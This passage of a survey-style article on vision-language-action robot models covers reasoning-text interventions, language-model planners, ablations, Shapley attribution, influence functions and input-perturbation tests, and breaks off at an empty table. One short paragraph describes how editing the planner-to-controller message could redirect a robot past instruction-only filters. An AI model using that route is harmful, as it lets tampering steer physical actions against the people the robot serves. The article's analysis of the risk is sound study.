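*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of intervention to DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that writes a passage of reasoning before every chunk of 10 actions. The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 rollouts of each combination on LIBERO-Goal.

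| Instruction | Reasoning before each chunk | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written by the model from the correct instruction, then inserted | 59.3% |

The last two rows use the same starting scenes and the same wrong instructions. Inserting the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with gains of 10.0 to 86.7 points across all 10 tasks, so the text clearly affects what the robot does.

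However, the reasoning text does not fully control the robot's actions. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning paired with a wrong instruction would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the gap was 38.0 points. With a correct instruction and wrong reasoning, the robot still succeeded in most rollouts. Supplying correct reasoning also meant removing the wrong reasoning, and the study did not include a run with the wrong instruction and no reasoning, which would separate the two effects.

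Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, obtained a very different result with a version of the same model. They left the instruction intact, changed the reasoning and ran the same 100 episodes each time. The episodes came from LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, textures and surrounding objects in the LIBERO tasks.

| Reasoning given to the action output | Success |
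|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
| Claims about what the gripper holds reversed | 87% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The edits changed the gripper command in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks, but not in the direction the text implied. Reversing the intended action changed the command less often than gibberish did.

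In a larger set of 1,509 episodes, the researchers compared each stated intention to grasp or release with the gripper's next movement. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement are probably not real mismatches, because a chunk covers only 10 steps and the text may refer to a grasp that comes later. This explains the opposite movements less well. When the text called for a release, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

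Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. All 10 LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the image fits every goal and only the language shows which one is meant. In the other LIBERO suites, the scene reveals more of the task. In earlier tests by Trinh and colleagues, replacing object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three suites. Karnik and colleagues drew on all four suites, and their 100 episodes were too few to reliably detect effects of a few points.

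The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name consistently, often with an object that was not in the scene, and their most striking result came when the instruction was wrong too. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the instruction was always correct, so the model did not need the reasoning text. Together, the results suggest that DeepThinkVLA uses its reasoning as one of several sources of information, and relies on it most when the image and instruction do not make clear what to do.

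Models differ in how much the reasoning and the instruction each influence the robot's actions. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another VLA, GraspVLA, in which researchers paired the model's reasoning with the wrong instruction. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

Written reasoning also had more influence in Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's text mentioned a green light for traffic going straight. When Karnik and colleagues substituted text that called for a stop, the predicted path changed and the car slowed down. They then used a second model to steer the reasoning towards correct statements without changing Alpamayo's weights. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions on 300 difficult driving clips fell from 15.3%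 to 10.7%. Across all 888 clips, the fall in collisions was small and not significant.

The same method made DeepThinkVLA's text more accurate but did not improve task success. The share of correct claims about what the gripper held rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Perhaps the difference is that a LIBERO instruction already names the object and where to put it, whereas a driving model has to work out when to brake.

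### General-purpose language models as planners

A general language model can also direct a robot without becoming a VLA. Depending on the interface, it has to produce a subgoal, a program or the movement itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several interfaces. When language models directly issued each movement of a simulated Franka arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of LIBERO tasks. In another set-up, the VLA MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

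Having language models supervise MolmoAct, accepting or overriding its proposals, raised success far above direct control, but every language model still did worse than MolmoAct alone on the 40 standard tasks. Because the proposals and the final commands were both visible, the researchers could count how often each supervisor intervened. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, overrode MolmoAct in cases where accepting its proposal would have worked. The strongest supervisors achieved some successes on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete, so a supervisor can help when the controller can't do a task but interfere when it can.

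Newer models are much better at controlling robots. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report from October 2026, describes a simulated contest in which four general models used the same control software. They beat specialised robot policies at instruction following and spatial understanding, but a specialised policy called Paimon beat all four at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

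By late November, general language models held the top two places in the robot-control index in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in that test.

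In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practises a task with a simulated humanoid five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on 10 new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. An engineer can read the notes and code to look for mistaken assumptions. But how much the language model contributed to a success depends on what its code calls. A command to walk forward leaves balance to a pretrained walking policy, while a command to each joint does not.

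### The case for an explicit boundary

The main advantage is that engineers can test planning or control while holding the other fixed. In the RoboColiseum contest, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After the testers added a hint to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot with both hands. The arms could evidently perform the movement, so the robot had failed by choosing the wrong place to grip.

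Removing information from the planner can locate faults in a similar way. One model put a block into a box in all four layouts tested when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without that record. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures suggest a problem with memory rather than grasping.

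A boundary also lets developers replace or train one part separately. HAMSTER's planner can learn from easy-to-collect data that contain no robot movements, because people can draw a path on an image. A written subgoal remains available when the robot acts, whereas a stop-gradient separates parts only during training.

These advantages depend on the message controlling the action. When Karnik and colleagues corrected DeepThinkVLA's false claim that the robot was holding cream cheese, the next movements hardly changed. An engineer who read that claim and saw the empty gripper could therefore wrongly blame the failure on this mistake. Such a test is easier to interpret if the low-level policy receives only images and a subgoal, but the engineer still has to run it.

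A message that does govern the action also creates a security risk. Anyone who can edit the text passed from planning to control can redirect the robot without changing the instruction or the camera input, and filters that check only the user's instruction would miss the edit.

### The case against it

Text can omit details the controller needs. "Pick up the spoon" does not give the angle of the handle, and a planner that works only from a written description may not have that information either. Berman and colleagues tested this by replacing the images given to language models with detailed descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 made slightly less progress on manipulation tasks with the descriptions than with the images. Older Claude models made more progress with the descriptions, apparently because they had trouble extracting spatial detail from images. The disadvantage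 of using text therefore grows as the planner's own vision improves.

A more precise message can recover some of the detail. Berman and colleagues gave models a marker they could move over the gripper camera's image to identify the object under it and get that object's distance. With it, Mythos Preview's success rate on 10 tasks rose from 6% to 32%. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, which uses 978,743 robot recordings, also finds that effective reasoning includes concrete guidance, such as descriptions of the gripper's movement and paths drawn in the image. These messages are still readable, so the loss of detail comes more from using ordinary sentences than from having a readable boundary.

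Delay is harder to avoid. Embodied chain-of-thought produced about 350 tokens per step, compared with seven for OpenVLA. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) made robot reasoning three times faster while still improving on policies that do not reason. General language models are slower still. In Berman and colleagues' tests, they produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, while direct control of a legged robot would need about 83. The researchers paused the simulator between commands, so the scores do not include the harm from this delay.

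A hierarchical system can hide some of the delay by letting a fast policy act while the planner works, as PaLM-E did. But if the spoon slips just after the planner writes its subgoal, the policy has to handle the slip without the planner until the next subgoal arrives. Feedback from execution also matters. In the RoboColiseum tests, removing feedback on how far the movement had deviated from the command lowered instruction-following success from 90% to 80%. It also raised the average number of planning decisions from 16.7 to 35.6 and the time taken from 33 to 58 minutes.

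The last objection is that separately trained parts do not learn to compensate for each other's weaknesses. If PaLM-E's low-level policy often missed thin objects, the planner's weights would not change in response, and the planner might keep issuing the same subgoal. Joint training can adapt both parts, which Stulp and colleagues list as an advantage of connecting an action expert to a VLM. However, it can also weaken the model's response to language, as it seems to have done in π0.

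The evidence that a boundary itself causes a large loss is weaker. MolmoAct did worse under supervision, but its supervisors were general language models not trained for that role, so a better supervisor might remove the loss without joint training. Paimon's lead over general models in manipulation is also inconclusive, because the systems differ in their training data as well as their interfaces. A direct test would train the same planner and controller on the same demonstrations, with and without a shared error signal, and keep the written message between them in both versions. Editing that message afterwards would show whether joint training had improved the plan or taught the controller to work around it.

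## Crediting a gain to a component by training and comparing variants

Most VLAs have no message between planning and control that an engineer could read and edit. Researchers therefore usually find out what a module or training ingredient contributes through an ablation, in which they train the system with and without it and compare how often the robot succeeds.

### What an ablation measures

Suppose a robot picks up spoons in 40% of trials with one plain camera, and in 80% if it also has a wrist camera, a depth sensor or both. Removing either device from the fully equipped robot leaves success at 80%, so a developer who ran only those tests would conclude that neither matters. But adding either one to the robot with only the plain camera raises success by 40 points.

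Let v(S) be the success rate with the set of parts S, and let N be the full set. Removing part i from the full system gives its contribution as v(N) − v(N \ {i}). Adding it to the bare system gives v({i}) − v(∅). These two values are guaranteed to be equal only if the parts' effects are additive.

Joint training makes disagreement likely because the parts adapt to one another. If a developer leaves out a part and trains the rest, the remaining weights may learn to compensate, as they did when researchers deleted some of OpenVLA's language channels and then retrained it. A part can also be useful only with another. For example, a stop-gradient needs action tokens to train the backbone behind it. An ablation shows how well the robot would have done if developers had trained it without the part, not what the part does in the finished robot.

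### Two chances to train the encoder

One experiment in *VLM4VLA* tests all four combinations of two changes, so it shows how credit for a gain can be shared between two components. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing the vision encoder during policy training roughly halved success on SimplerEnv for two Qwen models. They then asked whether the encoder could learn what it needed before policy training.

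They trained the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B in two stages, using the real photographs and recorded movements in BridgeData V2. In the first stage, the model learned to output movements as FAST tokens, formatted as answers to questions. In the second, they added the usual small action output and trained the model as a policy. They trained the language layers in both stages and either trained or froze the encoder in each stage.

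| SimplerEnv success | Encoder frozen in policy training | Encoder trained in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen in the action-token stage | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Encoder trained in the action-token stage | 45.7% | 59.4% |

Training the encoder only in the action-token stage adds 17.7 points to the 28.0% baseline, and training it only during policy training adds 28.3. If the gains were independent, doing both would add 46.0 points, but it adds 31.4. The interaction effect is the difference:

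v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither) = 59.4 − 45.7 − 56.3 + 28.0 = −14.6

A negative interaction means the two changes partly substitute for each other. Training the encoder in the first stage adds 17.7 points if the encoder is frozen afterward, but only 3.1 if it is trained further.

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide such a joint gain. It comes from game theory, where it splits a payoff among players who cooperate. Imagine adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each part adds when its turn comes. A part's Shapley value is its average over all orders. For n parts, this gives

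φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. With two parts there are only two orders, so the shares are

action-token stage: (17.7 + 3.1) / 2 = 10.4

policy training: (28.3 + 13.7) / 2 = 21.0

The shares add up to 31.4, with each part credited with half of the interaction. They summarize the gain fairly but are a poor guide to choosing what to add next. A developer who already trains the encoder during policy training should expect about 3 more points from the action-token stage, not 10. The calculation also requires a trained system for every combination of parts, so ten design choices would require 1,024 systems.

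The overlap probably occurs because both stages teach the encoder much the same thing, but a ceiling could produce the same pattern. When Qwen3-VL-4B is trained without the action-token stage and with nothing frozen, it already succeeds in 95.8% of eggplant trials. Almost all the remaining room for improvement is in the carrot and spoon tasks and in cube stacking, where the model never succeeds.

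Both stages used only real photographs, so the 17.7-point gain confirms that training the encoder does more than adapt it to simulated images. Extra training of the language layers does not explain the gain either, because models that went through the action-token stage with the encoder frozen scored almost the same as models that skipped it. The models that skipped it scored 27.6% with a frozen encoder and 56.3% with a trained one.

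Zhang and colleagues conclude that features suited to answering questions lack the detail needed for control. The result fits this explanation, but the encoder also became familiar with the WidowX arm and its tables during the first stage. Training a version to caption the same photographs would separate the effect of action labels from that of familiar scenes.

### How much of the difference is noise

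Each figure in the table comes from 96 rollouts. The standard error of a success rate p measured over n independent rollouts is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a rate near 50% and 96 rollouts, the standard error is about 5 points. The interaction combines four such rates, so their variances add and its standard error is about 10 points. The estimate of −14.6 therefore has a 95% interval from roughly −34 to +5, which includes zero.

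Some of the other conclusions are better supported. The 28.3-point gain from training the encoder during policy training is about four standard errors from zero, and the 17.7-point gain from the action-token stage is about two and a half. Each Shapley share has a standard error of about 5 points. The two shares differ by 10.6 points, with a standard error of about 7, so it is uncertain which is larger.

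The formula somewhat overstates this kind of noise because the four tasks have very different success rates. It also leaves out variation between training runs, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. They tested ten checkpoints of each model with three ways of executing its action chunks, and reported the best result. If those 30 scores were independent and the settings equally good, the best would exceed the true rate by about 10 points on average. The real scores are surely correlated, so the bias is smaller. It cancels to the extent that it affects all variants equally, but it favours variants whose scores fluctuate more.

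Many robot studies use far fewer rollouts. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the 95% interval for a single task at about ±30 points with 10 trials and ±10 with 100, for success rates near 50%. A review, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), quotes a warning from a team at the Toyota Research Institute that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". For each combination of task, policy and condition, the team runs 50 rollouts on real robots and 200 in simulation. It randomizes the order of the policies and doesn't tell the people running the trials which one they are testing.

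More rollouts do not always help. According to the review, the support for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested. A hundred attempts to pick up five new objects give a precise success rate for those five but little evidence about a sixth.

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many rollouts as detecting a difference of the same size between two variants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference near 50% success, a researcher needs about 390 rollouts for each of two variants. A 10-point interaction needs about 780 for each of four. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tries to reduce the number of rollouts with sequential tests, in which researchers check the evidence as it accumulates and stop once it is strong enough. Its method also accepts scores that are more informative than success or failure.

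### Design choices whose effect changes sign

Tests with enough rollouts can reveal large interactions between the parts of a VLA. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained 63 variants built from the same families of vision encoder and language model, and tested each in about 1,000 rollouts on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO. They varied the action head, the part that outputs actions. One version started with random weights, and another as a copy of the language model's last layers.

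| Change | Effect with random weights | Effect with copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching instead of an absolute-error loss | +2.6 points | −4.4 points |
| Four passes through the head instead of one | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Transformer head instead of a simpler network | −6.3 points | +0.8 points |

Flow matching improved results with a random head but worsened them with a copied head, so a developer's decision to keep it would depend on which head they tested. The interaction between the loss and the starting weights is −7.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 from the rollouts. Variation between training runs makes this estimate less certain. Five repeated runs of two of the models varied by 1.2 and 1.5 points, and most variants had only one run. The flow-matching head with copied weights also has a different internal structure from the random one, so the starting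 weights may not fully explain the reversal.

The benefit of the data also depended on the head. Skipping an initial training stage on DROID lowered performance by about 2 points with the copied head and the absolute-error loss, but by about 22 points with flow matching. Reporting either figure as DROID's contribution without naming the model would be misleading.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a head initialized with copied weights can already use the backbone's internal states, while one initialized with random weights has to learn both how to use them and how to move. Extra techniques, such as flow matching, may partly compensate for this difficulty. They present this as an interpretation because they varied the fit between head and backbone only through the starting weights.

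### What a better backbone adds

Pretraining as a whole clearly improves performance. When Zhang and colleagues trained three VLAs from random weights, the models succeeded on 14.5% to 18.2% of SimplerEnv tasks, compared with 46.8% to 55.3% for the same architectures with pretrained weights. On CALVIN, the 7B model completed 1.769 tasks per sequence when trained from random weights and 4.057 when pretrained. RT-2's developers had also found that training from scratch worked badly.

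Starting from random weights removes many things at once, including what the encoder learned, what the language layers learned and how the two fit together. The models trained from scratch also used the same settings and number of steps as the pretrained ones. They might have improved with longer training, so the gap may overstate how much pretraining helps.

Once a model has some pretraining, better general ability does not reliably make it a better robot controller. Zhang and colleagues used the same recipe to build policies from nine VLMs, then compared each policy's success with its VLM's scores on general image-and-text tests.

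| VLM | Trainable weights | CALVIN tasks completed (of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8B | 3.856 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3B | 4.057 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1B | 4.142 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4B | 3.943 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8B | 4.035 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.1B | 4.075 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
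| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9B | 3.506 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0B | 3.406 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7B | 3.096 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Correlation with general ability | | 0.839 | −0.358 | −0.194 |

Kosmos-2, the smallest model and one of the oldest, came last on CALVIN and first on SimplerEnv. General ability correlated with success only on CALVIN, and that correlation may mostly reflect a difference between model families, because the six Qwen models took the top six places there and the smallest of them did best. The researchers also measured general ability differently for PaliGemma and Kosmos-2, using fewer tests and then reducing the scores by hand.

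Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship on the other two benchmarks. The comparison does show that a developer can't choose a backbone from its general test scores alone.

The same study compared PaliGemma-1 with π0, which adds an action expert to that VLM. On CALVIN, π0 completed 3.509 tasks on average and PaliGemma-1 completed 3.506, so the expert added nothing measurable. On SimplerEnv, π0 scored 60.4% and PaliGemma-1 55.3%, a gap of about one standard error.

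This π0 was a reimplementation, trained on the same data as the other models and without information about the arm's position. The result therefore applies to the expert's architecture under this recipe, not to the π0 that Physical Intelligence released. The comparison also doesn't measure speed, one of the main reasons for using an expert. Because flow matching starts from random noise, the same policy's success rate from the same starting scene could vary by as much as 20 points in either direction across repeated rollouts. The researchers therefore ran π0 240 times on each SimplerEnv task.

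### Teaching the backbone robot-related skills

Developers often train a VLM on skills that seem relevant to robots before turning it into a policy. Zhang and colleagues tested seven versions of this extra training on CALVIN. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they tried pointing at locations, judging sizes and distances, and two sets of questions about robot recordings. With the 7B model, they tried a broad set of planning and pointing tasks, generating images and depth maps, and a mixture of robot-related and general questions.

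None of the seven improved CALVIN performance, even when the VLM had become much better at the skill. Training on one set of robot questions raised the VLM's score on that set's own test by 60% but lowered its CALVIN score from 3.856 to 3.760. Across all seven, the CALVIN score fell by between 0.009 and 0.181. With 1,000 sequences per model, the standard error of a difference is about 0.08, so most of the drops could be noise. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these skills do not help than that they do harm.

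A November 2026 study found a skill that does help. Thiagarajan, Anirudh and Balaji (2026), in *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B to judge whether a proposed grasp would work. The model receives an image and the position, orientation and width of a gripper. It then has to describe how the fingers would meet the object and give the grasp a score between 0 and 1. The target score is

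r = 1 / (1 + d / d̃)

where d is the distance from the proposed grasp to the nearest one known to work, and d̃ is the median distance for failed grasps in the same scene. A near miss therefore gets a higher score than a grasp that misses the object entirely. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for putting similar grasps in the right order.

The researchers then discarded the scoring task and used the backbone to initialize a robot policy. With the *VLM4VLA* recipe, LIBERO success rose from 71.1% to 78.2% and the CALVIN score from 3.94 to 4.14. They used a stronger policy design to find out which component was responsible for the gains.

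| Extra training before the policy | LIBERO-Plus | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 4.36 |
| Robot questions, first dataset | 86.4% | 4.38 |
| Robot questions, second dataset | 87.3% | 4.34 |
| Producing a successful grasp | 85.9% | 4.32 |
| Predicting collision and stability | 87.5% | 4.42 |
| Graded scores | 88.1% | 4.45 |
| Graded scores, trained for longer | 88.2% | 4.46 |
| Graded scores, then ranking | 88.8% | 4.54 |
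| Same as above, with answers shuffled among grasps | 82.6% | 4.27 |

Each row averages three training runs. The differences are small, but the researchers made them easier to detect by training the variants with the same random seeds and data order, then subtracting scores within each seed. This removes much of the variation the variants share. With the first seed, for example, the ordinary model scored 86.4% and the fully trained one 88.0%, both below their averages. The gain on LIBERO-Plus was 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds.

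The controls rule out several simpler explanations. Longer training on graded scores added almost nothing, so the gain from ranking does not come from extra computation. Questions about robots again had little effect. The shuffled version was trained on the same images and grasps for as long as the full version, so exposure alone cannot explain the gain. However, shuffling also teaches the model false things, so its drop below the ordinary model does not show what neutral training would do.

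Thiagarajan and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen throughout the grasp training, and the later policy still improved. Training the language layers alone can therefore help with a suitable task, even though training them to output FAST tokens did not help in the action-token experiment. All of these tests took place in simulation, and the extra training covered only grasps with a two-fingered gripper.

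### Ablations whose result depends on the task

PaLM-E had already shown in 2023 that training a component can help with one task and hurt another. Unfreezing the language model made PaLM-E worse at detecting failed actions but better at judging whether an action was possible. Driess and colleagues report two measures that help explain the difference: precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of actual positives that it finds.

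| Task | Language model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting failure | Frozen | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Detecting failure | Trained | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Judging what is possible | Frozen | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Judging what is possible | Trained | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of positive answers for each case that is actually positive. Unfreezing raised this ratio from 1.04 to 1.38 in failure detection and from 0.84 to 0.96 in judging what is possible. The extra positive answers helped in judging what is possible, where the model had been too cautious, and hurt in failure detection, where it had not been. This change may partly explain the opposite results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because recall in failure detection fell slightly instead of rising.

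The effect of PaLM-E's data mixture also depended on how much of the robot's own data the model had. With only 320 training examples of each kind of planning problem, adding data from other robots and the web more than doubled the success rate, a gain of more than 40 percentage points. When the robot's own training data covered 96,000 scenes, a model trained on those data alone solved 96.0% and 93.4% of the two kinds of problem, and one trained on the full mixture solved 97.5% and 95.2%.

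The mixture raised the F1 score for judging what was possible from 0.78 to 0.87, but made no difference to detecting failure. Driess and colleagues added the web data and the other robots' data together in these comparisons, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

### Tracing behaviour to individual demonstrations

Researchers can also ask which training examples caused a behaviour. The direct method is to leave out one demonstration, retrain the robot and compare its behaviour before and after. They could also calculate a Shapley value for each demonstration, but both methods require far too many training runs for a large model.

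Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without retraining. As *Quality over Quantity* (2026) explains, they approximate how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more in the loss. For a training example z and some measured outcome f, the influence is

Ψ = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, and ∇f shows how the outcome f changes with the weights. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. A positive Ψ means more training on z would increase f.

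*Quality over Quantity* uses the loss on held-out data as its outcome, but a low loss does not guarantee that a robot will succeed. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) instead score demonstrations by the robot's results. They run the trained policy, label each rollout R = 1 for success or R = −1 for failure, and estimate how much each demonstration raised the probability of the actions the robot took. A demonstration's score is this influence multiplied by R and averaged over the rollouts, so raising the probability of actions in failed rollouts lowers the score.

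In one test, a Franka arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but the horizontal ones more often had a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. After *CUPID* removed half of the demonstrations, many of them horizontal pulls against white, a policy retrained on the rest succeeded in 84%. A rival method that compared successful and failed rollouts wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book.

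These policies were much smaller than a VLA, but demonstrations chosen with them also improved π0. Applying the standard calculation to π0 and 50 tasks would take about 8,055 GPU-hours. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about 26 by compressing the gradients and approximating H⁻¹. The researchers tested the resulting scores on six tasks with real ALOHA arms, running 25 trials per task. π0 succeeded in 60.0% of trials with all the demonstrations, 68.0% with the two thirds that *ATHENA* selected, and 50.0% with a random two thirds.

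The lead over the random selection is more than three standard errors, so the scores contain information about which demonstrations help. The lead over the full dataset is less than one and a half standard errors and could be chance. In simulation, removing the worst-scoring 10% of the data for π0 also raised π0.5's success rate from 57.0% to 67.3%, which suggests that the scores partly reflect properties of the demonstrations that aren't specific to one model.

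Influence scores have the same weakness as single ablations. If two demonstrations teach the same grasp, removing either may change little, while removing both could leave the policy unable to perform it. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that selecting demonstrations by their individual scores ignores such interactions. The scores are also noisy when computed from few rollouts, and the rankings in the paper's simulated tasks needed between 25 and 100 rollouts to settle.

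So far, these methods have traced behaviour only to the demonstrations used to train a small policy or fine-tune a VLA. Xu and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to pretraining, where the data are far more varied. If a robot recognises an unusual spoon, *ATHENA* can identify the fine-tuning demonstrations that helped it reach for the spoon, but not the web images from which the VLM learned what a spoon looks like.

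## Testing what the policy relies on by changing its inputs

Researchers use ablations and influence scores to look for causes in training, which requires the training data and often many new training runs. They can test a finished policy with fewer resources by keeping its weights fixed and changing its inputs. If a robot picks up the spoon when asked to, a researcher can ask for the fork, move the spoon or black out a camera. A consistent change in the robot's behavior shows that the policy depends on that input.

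### Why a high success rate is weak evidence

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a LIBERO task by its instruction, its surroundings, its objects, their starting positions and the condition for success. Only the starting positions change between training and testing, and by too little for a person to notice. A policy could therefore score well by recognising the scene and repeating the movement demonstrated in it, without using the instruction or even recognising the object it picks up.

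How well this shortcut works depends on the suite. In the object suite, the robot has to put a named grocery item in a basket. Each task has its own arrangement of items, so the image is enough to identify the task. In the goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task.

### Changing the scene

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) changed seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks one at a time and tested ten models. The table shows success rates for four of them.

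| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Reworded instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| Background textures | 25.3% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
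| Object layout | 31.6% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 77.1% |

Averaged over all ten models, a different viewpoint or starting pose lowered success by about 60 points, and a new background or a reworded instruction by about 25.

Some of the differences between models come from their cameras. OpenVLA-OFT has a wrist camera as well as an external one, and the viewpoint test moves only the external one. A version without the wrist camera scored 16.8% in that test, while the version with it scored 59.7%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of rollouts. When they blacked out every camera, success fell to almost zero, so these policies do depend on vision.

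The researchers also combined changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each pair. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of the interaction has the same sign as

s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁

This measure is zero when the two effects multiply. For example, if each change alone lowers success from 100% to 80%, both together should lower it to 64%. The measured values were consistently negative, so combined changes lowered success more than multiplying the separate effects would predict. Testing one input at a time can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

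More varied training data removes part of the problem. After fine-tuning on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. At least one newer model, the policy in *ΔWAM* (October 2026), does much better with changed starting poses. It scores 96.2% on them and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall, 2.1 points above π0.5.

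Moving the object the robot has to pick up is a more direct test of whether the policy locates it. Several of the models that Fei and colleagues tested lost little when extra objects appeared on the table, but success dropped sharply when the target moved. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the target moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 still had some successes until about 0.4. When positions changed in the goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts and the other two in none. These gaps are far larger than sampling noise. The official protocol, which *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows, uses only 200 episodes per suite and type of change, and even that gives a standard error of at most 3.5 points.

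Zhou and colleagues show failures on this test in which the arm goes to where the object stood in the demonstrations, rather than reaching for the right place and grasping clumsily. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the gripper closed on empty air, and when they put alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup. These examples come from a single task, and the researchers don't say how often such errors occurred.

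A policy that reaches for an object's old position after the object is moved may still have detected the object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0.5 attended to the moved object, but its arm still mostly went to the old position. A test that changes only the input cannot distinguish a policy's failure to detect the object from its failure to use what it detected.

### Changing the instruction

Rewording instructions lowered success only slightly in *LIBERO-Plus*, either because the models could handle the new wording or because they hardly used the instruction. To test which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success in the object suite stayed about the same. They then named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success at the new task was close to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original one. The researchers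 conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

Zhou and colleagues similarly found that a robot given the instruction "xxx" still put the salad dressing in the basket. But they also report that models are very sensitive to small changes in wording. Both findings can be true only if how much the policy depends on language varies between tasks or models.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, show that it varies with both. They tested five VLAs with the correct instruction and with an empty one. One of the five, X-VLA, has about one billion parameters and is designed for several types of robot. Each cell gives success with the correct instruction, then with the empty one.

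| Model | Object suite | Spatial suite | Goal suite | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
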